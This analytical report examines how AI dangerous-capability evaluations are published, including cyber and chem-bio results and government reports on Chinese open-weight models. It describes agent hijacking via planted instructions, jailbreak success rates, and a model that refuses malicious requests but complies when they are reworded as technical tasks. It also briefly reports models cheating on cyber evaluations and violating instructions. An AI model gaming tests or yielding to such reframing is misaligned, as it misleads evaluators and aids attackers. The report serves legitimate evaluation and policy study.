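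## How weapons-related results are reported for domestic models

Testers often publish their findings about Western models, although the proposal to share methods and withhold findings seems to be based on the assumption that such findings are normally kept secret. UK AISI and American developers have published many cyber results for named models. In chemistry and biology, they usually publish scores or conclusions but withhold the test questions. This is nearly the reverse of the proposal, because the questions are part of the method.

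### Named cyber results

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", and averaged 22 of its 32 steps across attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment.

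UK AISI then published similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, summarised in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That report put Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert-level tasks rather than 73%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, UK AISI added results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and raised GPT-5.5's count on "The Last Ones" from two to three.

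| Model | Expert-level tasks | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 73%, later 68.6% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Readers can judge how meaningful the differences are because UK AISI published the number of attempts. The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, so alone it is weak evidence that the newer version is better. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, and this makes the improvement more convincing.

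On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy". Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose builders had not deliberately included a route to the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

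The proposal would withhold findings of this kind. A rival that read them would learn how reliably the models work and what an attack might cost. UK AISI's statement that the models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography is too general to show a rival how to repeat the attack.

The institute also published the test's weaknesses. It had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A misconfigured router let the models start further inside the network than the designers had intended.

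Publishing the results helped defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's security, used them to urge British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Without the test's details, readers would have had trouble judging either message.

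UK AISI added that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI probably meant that the test had not reached the models' limits, rather than that it was keeping results secret, because the reason it gave was the novel behaviour it had seen during the test.

Developers also publish alarming conclusions about their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its safety framework. A company has commercial reasons to advertise a powerful model, but this announcement also made restrictions on the model's use more likely.

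The US government is moving some of its own testing out of public view. Federal agencies had until 1 August to set up the classified process that President Trump ordered for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026). CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November, so the public now depends heavily on a British institute and the developers for information about American models.

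### Chemistry and biology without model names

UK AISI is more guarded about biology. Its 2026 blog reports that measured a named model's dangerous capabilities were about cybersecurity. Its two "Chem-Bio" posts that year were about filtering dangerous data out of a model's training and about rebuilding biological software.

UK AISI's main public account of chemical and biological capabilities is its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, without naming the model. UK AISI says it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. It mostly treated cyber results the same way in that report, but for cyber it later published results for named models elsewhere.

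The institute used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. It reported scores relative to those of experts, most of whom had PhDs. On the biology set, the best models scored up to 60% above the experts.

Readers can work out the absolute score from a relative one if the tester also publishes the baseline. The experts scored 38% in biology, so a score 60% higher is 1.6 × 38%, or about 61%. The 60% must be a proportion, not percentage points, because the same chart shows 2022 models 40% below the experts, and 40 points below 38% would be a negative score. UK AISI probably chose relative scores because they are easier to understand, not to keep the absolute ones secret.

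The institute also published evidence of uplift. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading model as for those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but UK AISI also reported that novices with a model's help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

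It did withhold details of its high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". For one set of tests, in which models gave advice based on photographs of laboratory work, it published three expert baselines (42%, 48% and 64%) without naming the tasks, so readers can see that models had overtaken experts but not at which procedures.

Publishing a model's name can also be hazardous. UK AISI's testers needed about 10 minutes to get one model to answer requests related to biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute called them Model A and Model B. Naming the one with weaker safeguards would have helped attackers choose a target. Anonymity is less useful for capability scores, since few companies make leading models and an outsider could probably match many of the jumps in a dated chart to known releases.

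Developers often publish a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The public can't check that judgement without knowing what evidence would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion.

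Some chemistry results combine the two approaches. Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem, its private chemistry test. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%, FedScoop reported. Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. That finding is useful to people working on safeguards, and Scale could publish it without releasing the questions.

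### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

Test designers have found different ways to separate the safe part of a biological test from the hazardous part. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are meant to be safe for anyone to read. The questions cover knowledge that underlies or resembles what an attacker would need, and the designers removed those they considered too sensitive.

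Anyone can run WMDP and check anyone else's score, so a Chinese laboratory can check an American laboratory's result. But questions that are safer to publish measure the danger less directly. A model that scores poorly probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that scores well may still be unable to guide someone through making one.

WMDP is also old. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites research in which scores on WMDP's biology questions levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some of the questions or answers are wrong. With scores levelling off, the test is of little use for comparing today's best models.

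The biosecurity organisation SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It keeps the questions private and publishes the scores. In each of the 322 questions, a model has to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. These questions come closer to testing a real obstacle than WMDP's do, because much of the difficulty of laboratory work comes from needing practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. Virologists averaged only about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

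Outsiders can still misread the scores if they don't know the test's format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version that asks for all the correct answers, though it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

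That nine-point difference is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error with 322 questions is about four points. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling that hid the improvement. The problem remains even though these models are now well out of date, and a tester can disclose the question format without revealing anything dangerous.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

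- The threat: which attacker and which capability the test concerns, what score would show that the capability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer.
- The test: how many questions it has, what form the answers take, and who or what graded them.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what they did to bring out its full ability.
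- Performance: the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- Baselines: how people did on the same test and who they were, or why no human comparison was possible.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long the staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Most STREAM criteria have a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including how the testers prompted the model and which tools it had. Full credit requires detail, such as token limits and, if possible, example prompts. Following STREAM therefore means publishing much of the material that Bucknall and colleagues thought might be too sensitive to share with a rival.

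Developers may leave out little-known details about particular pathogens and information that could help someone obtain a weapon or complete a critical part of an attack. They may also leave out sensitive elicitation methods, including ways of defeating safeguards. They don't lose credit for these omissions if they give the details to an independent third party, such as UK AISI, and publish a statement from it.

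A redacted example can still be informative. McCaslin and colleagues invented one in which the question asks for a protocol to modify a pathogen. They blacked out the pathogen's name, the property to be changed and the steps of the answer, but left in the type of steps, their approximate length and the question's difficulty relative to the rest. Readers can see that the test requires a long practical procedure rather than a fact, which is what they most need to know to interpret the score.

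In another invented example, the testers announce in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. Publishing the threshold partly reveals what the testers consider safe, but without it outsiders can't tell whether the testers changed the threshold after seeing the score.

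STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get top marks. McCaslin and colleagues intended this, since a full description would let outside experts see that the test was poor.

### Who sees the unredacted results

The developer normally has its own full results and shares many details with selected outsiders, including government institutes. Independent testers also see some of the material. SecureBio assesses models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for biological risks before release and has published the principles it follows.

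UK AISI's chemical and biological team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (UK AISI, 2026). This list does not include ordinary scientists or rival governments. Recipients, including allied governments, may not see every question and transcript behind a finding.

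Redaction may become less effective as models improve. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to limit misuse. UK AISI and SecureBio built ReproBAIT to test whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information. If agents can do this well, withholding part of a method will prevent less misuse than developers expect. The same might apply to partly redacted evaluation methods.

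### Judging a claim without the evidence

An outsider can check some claims using only harmless details. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. On a test of that size, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 8.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 43% to 77%. Readers can therefore tell, without seeing the questions, that such a test can't detect small differences between models.

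The number of questions doesn't show whether they are relevant, though. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's test required a model to recall facts or to plan, or to give a summary or technical detail. A model might be good at recalling facts or summarising and still be little help to an attacker. One redacted example would have made the type of question much clearer, and publishing a single question would do little to help future models memorise the test.

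Human scores help too, if the people and the model took the same test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. But Reed and colleagues disclosed that Gemini took an easier version of the VCT than the experts did, which favored the model on that test.

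Readers depend on the third party for the parts that must stay secret. Its statement is more useful if it describes what the third party saw and checked than if it only endorses the developer's conclusion. The third party's independence also matters. CAISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them. SecureBio partly addresses this problem by publishing its principles, so readers can compare its conduct with its promises.

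Such a statement would reassure a rival less. Beijing has little reason to trust a British agency that shares its findings with allied governments, and Washington would probably doubt a Chinese agency just as much. STREAM's solution therefore suits a developer's own public better than an exchange between rivals.

Even a trustworthy third party may miss problems that appear only in the transcripts. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score may therefore include tasks a model passed without using the skill the test was meant to measure. When testers withhold the transcripts, outsiders should at least ask whether someone independent looked for cheating.

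### Whether redaction hides weak tests

Critics of current reporting worry that a developer could use security as an excuse to hide a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often report results from private tests with little documentation, and that some report only scores for models with safeguards on, which can make a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. They point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety, citing Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

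These comparisons show that companies sometimes abuse control over safety evidence, but they don't show that AI developers have done so. The o3 result comes closest because the choice of format hid an improvement. But a test can mislead readers without any redaction or bad intent. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

The reply to the critics is that some details are dangerous, and that developers can withhold those and publish the rest. Reed and colleagues' comparison of three reports from spring 2025, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, is some evidence that this would work. They used 23 of STREAM's criteria and accepted security as a reason for an omission if a third party had vouched for it. At least one report satisfied 16 of the criteria fully or in part. But the best coverage of any single test was 11 of 20 applicable criteria in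 OpenAI's report, 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

Much of the missing information would have been harmless to publish. The other two companies published human scores on the VCT, which Google DeepMind left out, and only Google DeepMind published confidence intervals. Security might explain why none of the three gave example questions or full details of elicitation, but it explains less well why none said concretely what results would have changed its conclusions. These omissions are at least as likely to come from haste or habit as from deliberate concealment, especially since STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports.

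The three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time. They had the impression that reporting had been improving. When a developer withholds both its questions and its elicitation methods, readers still have to trust that a competent third party has examined them.

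## Government reports on a rival's open-weight models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish what it finds. Between September 2025 and September 2026 the center issued at least six such reports, one of them jointly with UK AISI. All of them cover open-weight models and give the models' names and scores. CAISI publishes these scores and keeps several of its tests private, whereas the proposal to share methods and withhold findings would keep such scores secret.

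### DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking

The first report, from 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It ran the downloaded DeepSeek weights instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

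The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow the planted instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

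In December 2025, CAISI published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It covered eight capability benchmarks and a test of censorship. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. On Cybench, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. In the censorship test, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese and about 7% when it was asked in English.

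### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months behind, or two

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed leading American models by about eight months, since its closest American match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with item response theory. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

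DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of only two months. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals about half a month of American progress. GPT-5 was about level with V4, so the best American score had risen by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month.

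The choice of tests explains more. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 was also well behind on a non-public set of abstract puzzles. The public problems may have been in V4's training data, or DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that favored V4. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results. But DeepSeek has no way to contest the PortBench score, because it can't inspect the test for faults like the ones Buchanan and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench.

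UK AISI got a different figure for the same model. It tested only cyber capabilities and found V4 comparable on short tasks to Opus 4.5, a gap of five months. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when Anthropic released it. The measured gap depends heavily on what testers ask a model to do.

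### GLM-5.2

CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, covers capabilities, security and safeguards. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released the model three weeks earlier. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The main cyber test was ExploitBench, the set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn 16 marks. The first are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and later ones are for reading and writing the computer's memory. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of all marks earned, so a model can score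 20% without completing a single attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, about half of GPT-5.5's score.

GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's had been. In HijackEval, a private test, agents work in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents that may contain planted instructions. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American models.

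GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a request was worded. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in CAISI's private cyber set, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards. Those tasks ask for attack code without stating a malicious purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI didn't check the answers for accuracy and measured detail partly by counting relevant keywords, so a model that gave long, wrong answers would appear more dangerous than one that gave short, correct ones. The result is good evidence about Z.ai's safeguards but weak evidence about whether GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

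### Kimi K3 and one success in ten

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. If the tasks were independent, zero successes in 41 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

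The result on "The Last Ones" is less certain. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 45%.

An attacker who can keep trying would need about two attempts on average to get one success if the success rate is 45%, and several hundred if it is 0.3%. UK AISI estimated that a full run costs $46 on GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 cost the same, a successful attack would cost between about $100 and $18,000. A serious criminal group could afford either sum, but the higher one would put off most amateurs.

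Ten attempts are still enough to show that Kimi K3 was behind the best American models, one of which succeeded in seven of ten. If Kimi K3 and that model were equally capable, a difference at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. These averages understate the gap because the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

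The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain little about hacking. This explanation is speculation based on an unproven accusation. If it is right, safeguards on American models also slow the spread of cyber capabilities to Chinese ones, though the next Chinese release shows that any such delay can be short.

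### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai itself published the model's ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's, and said the gain came from extending the training of the same base model, as reported in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

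| Model | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI, 8 July |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI, 8 July |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai, in My Big Plunge |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI, 8 July |
| Leading American models, average | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI, in The Decoder |

GLM-5.2's two scores differ by three points, probably because the testers ran the benchmark differently. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is no larger, so the table can't show which is better. Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the same as the British and American figure. Whether Z.ai copied a published number or got the same result independently, a public benchmark let a Chinese company and two Western governments report results on the same scale without any agreement between them.

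CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison because GLM-5.3 comes from a Chinese competitor, but anyone can download the model and check the GLM-5.3 results.

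### Public findings, private tests

These reports reverse the proposal to share evaluation methods and withhold dangerous-capability findings. CAISI tells everyone, including the Chinese government, what a named Chinese model can do, but withholds PortBench, HijackEval and its two sets of requests for testing safeguards. It also publishes much of its method, including the scaffold, token budgets, model settings and statistical formula.

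CAISI also does not keep the most dangerous tests private. ExploitBench, which tests attacking a browser, is public, while PortBench, which tests the harmless task of rewriting ordinary command-line programs, is private. CAISI almost certainly keeps PortBench private to prevent models from being trained on it. The safeguard sets are a mixed case, since a developer could also use a published list of harmful requests to train a model to refuse those requests and little else.

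Biology comes closest to the usual idea of secrecy. CAISI withholds the questions and publishes no finding about whether GLM-5.2's answers would work.

CAISI's practice makes sense if its main purpose is to inform Americans about a competitor's products. The US government has little reason to protect Z.ai's secrets, and a published weakness hurts Z.ai more than it hurts an American company. The practice is therefore not evidence that governments think capability findings are safe to publish in general. They might treat an unreleased American model differently.

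### Why open weights weaken the case for secrecy

A government could keep little secret about an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, since anyone with enough computing power can test it. Z.ai published scores on the day of release, and Anthropic published its analysis about six weeks later. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that the company Irregular tested the model privately in October and reported that it had succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, had violated instructions. The public would have known most of this even if CAISI had said nothing.

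Defenders also need the information more. Since the developer can't recall the copies, everyone else has to strengthen their own systems, which they can only do if someone tells them what threats to expect. Businesses that use Chinese models for ordinary work also need the results on hijacking. Many start-ups are in this position. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

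Timing makes some difference. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave defenders only four days before the weights were due. Z.ai used its longer, two-week delay for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Software companies already follow a similar rule when they tell those who can fix a problem before telling everyone. The partners could repair particular flaws the model had found, but two weeks is not enough for hospitals and banks to replace old systems.

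Publication still saves attackers some work. They can learn from these reports which free model is best at writing attack code and what a long run costs. They can also learn that GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests but not the same kind of work presented as a technical task. When UK AISI published how long two models' biological safeguards had held out, it withheld the models' names, whereas CAISI names GLM-5.2 as a model that answers sensitive biology questions. Naming GLM-5.2 carries less risk because anyone who has the weights can remove its refusals, but an amateur who doesn't know how might still benefit from knowing which model refuses least.

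Some information about open-weight models is still worth protecting. A tailored scaffold that doubled GLM-5.3's success rate, or a transcript of an attack on an unfixed flaw, would be hard for most people to reproduce quickly. CAISI's reports contain neither, and the scaffold they describe is the standard one that comes with Inspect.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

CAISI ran its capability tests on the American closed models with their system-level safeguards off. This is reasonable for comparing what the two countries' developers can build, but misleading for comparing what a criminal could get, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on.

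CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals in place and did not test versions of GLM-5.2 from which someone had removed them, though a criminal could use such a version. The capability tests therefore overstate how much the American models would help someone misuse them, and may understate how much the Chinese models would. CAISI discloses both choices. Its separate safeguard tests used the public versions of the American models, so readers can partly correct for the overstatement.

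Those safeguard tests raise the opposite complaint, because CAISI compared Chinese models without added filters to American services that had them. It ran the Chinese models as a user who had downloaded them would, and it warns that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to host a Chinese model itself, but less so for one that would buy access from Z.ai.

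CAISI took some care to test the Chinese models at their best. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that its setup worked. It also used Z.ai's prompt for mathematics, which raised GLM-5.2's scores. UK AISI acknowledges that its own tests slightly underestimate open models. An underestimate of that size wouldn't explain a gap as large as the one on ExploitBench, but it could make a real gap of three months look like four.

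Cost comparisons have depended on which American model was used. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI compared V4 with larger American models and found a much bigger difference. At advertised prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost $1.19 with V4 and about $85 with Opus 4.5, though V4 didn't get as far.

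The political tests are harder to defend as neutral. CAISI counts how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims, which is useful to a company that doesn't want its chatbot to censor answers about China. But these tests can't show whether American models repeat their own government's claims. MeriTalk notes that the four American models in the DeepSeek study did not include xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language.

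### How officials used the results

When CAISI published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". He added that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. But as MeriTalk pointed out, CAISI said in the report that its measurements had methodological limitations and that it was not asserting any model's superiority. *Tech war* (2025), in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, reported the "adversary AI" label alongside the test results.

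Lutnick's claim that American models were ahead was well supported for the best closed models but less so for open-weight ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.2% on CVE-Bench, and two months after Lutnick's statement, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%. The hijacking results also now look like weak support for his warning about foreign AI in general, since less than a year later GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack that CAISI tried.

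The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda when it reported on DeepSeek V4, and cited an independent index on which the gap between the US and China was steady rather than widening. An agenda could influence which tests CAISI chose and how it described them. There is no evidence that it changed the scores, and CAISI's later reports included findings that weakened the case that China was far behind.

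Officials have also used Chinese progress to argue for less regulation at home. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Trump's adviser David Sacks warned that state rules and proposals for federal approval of advanced models were "how you lose the AI race", according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The joint assessment a week later found Kimi K3 well behind in cyber capabilities, but it didn't test the coding and design skills for which others had ranked it highly.

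By November 2026 Congress was citing CAISI's work as evidence of danger. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited CAISI's and Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3 to argue that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which gives their argument some support. But UK AISI had already measured gaps of four to seven months in July, and the leading American models were scoring well above Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by then.

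The committees also described breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, the attacker did not need the model that CAISI had ranked highest, and the tool may have mattered as much as the model powering it. The committees put further material in a classified annex.

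Chinese developers have published their own scores, as DeepSeek did for V4 and Z.ai did for GLM-5.3. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has also run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance, and has published research on its tests of Chinese models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If each government published findings about the other's models, the exchange would be less one-sided than CAISI's reports, but Chinese testers would have less access than CAISI to the leading American models, which are closed.

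## Comparing Chinese and Western evaluation documents since 2024

Z.ai's use of ExploitBench, a Western benchmark, is one example of a wider overlap. Chinese and Western testers now name many of the same dangers, set thresholds in similar ways and run some of the same tests. They differ more over who must test a model and what happens after a bad result. Governments would gain little from formally sharing methods that both sides already use.

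### The main Chinese documents

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is the closest Chinese counterpart to Western developers' safety frameworks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, published the first version in 2025 and the second in July 2026. The laboratory has tested models against the framework and published the results. In November 2026, Concordia and Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

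The Chinese government has a separate document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework, from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in a Chinese official newspaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided that version and that many of China's leading experts on AI evaluation contributed to it. Version 3.0 appeared in September 2026.

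### Risk domains

The Shanghai and Concordia documents cover much the same risks as Western ones, though not every document covers all of these risks. "Loss of control" in the table means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

| Document | Cyberattacks | Biology and chemistry | Persuasion | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's report, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI research, deception, self-replication, collusion |
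| Concordia's risk monitor, third quarter of 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's report, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | AI research, deception, self-replication |
| Shanghai framework 2.0, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

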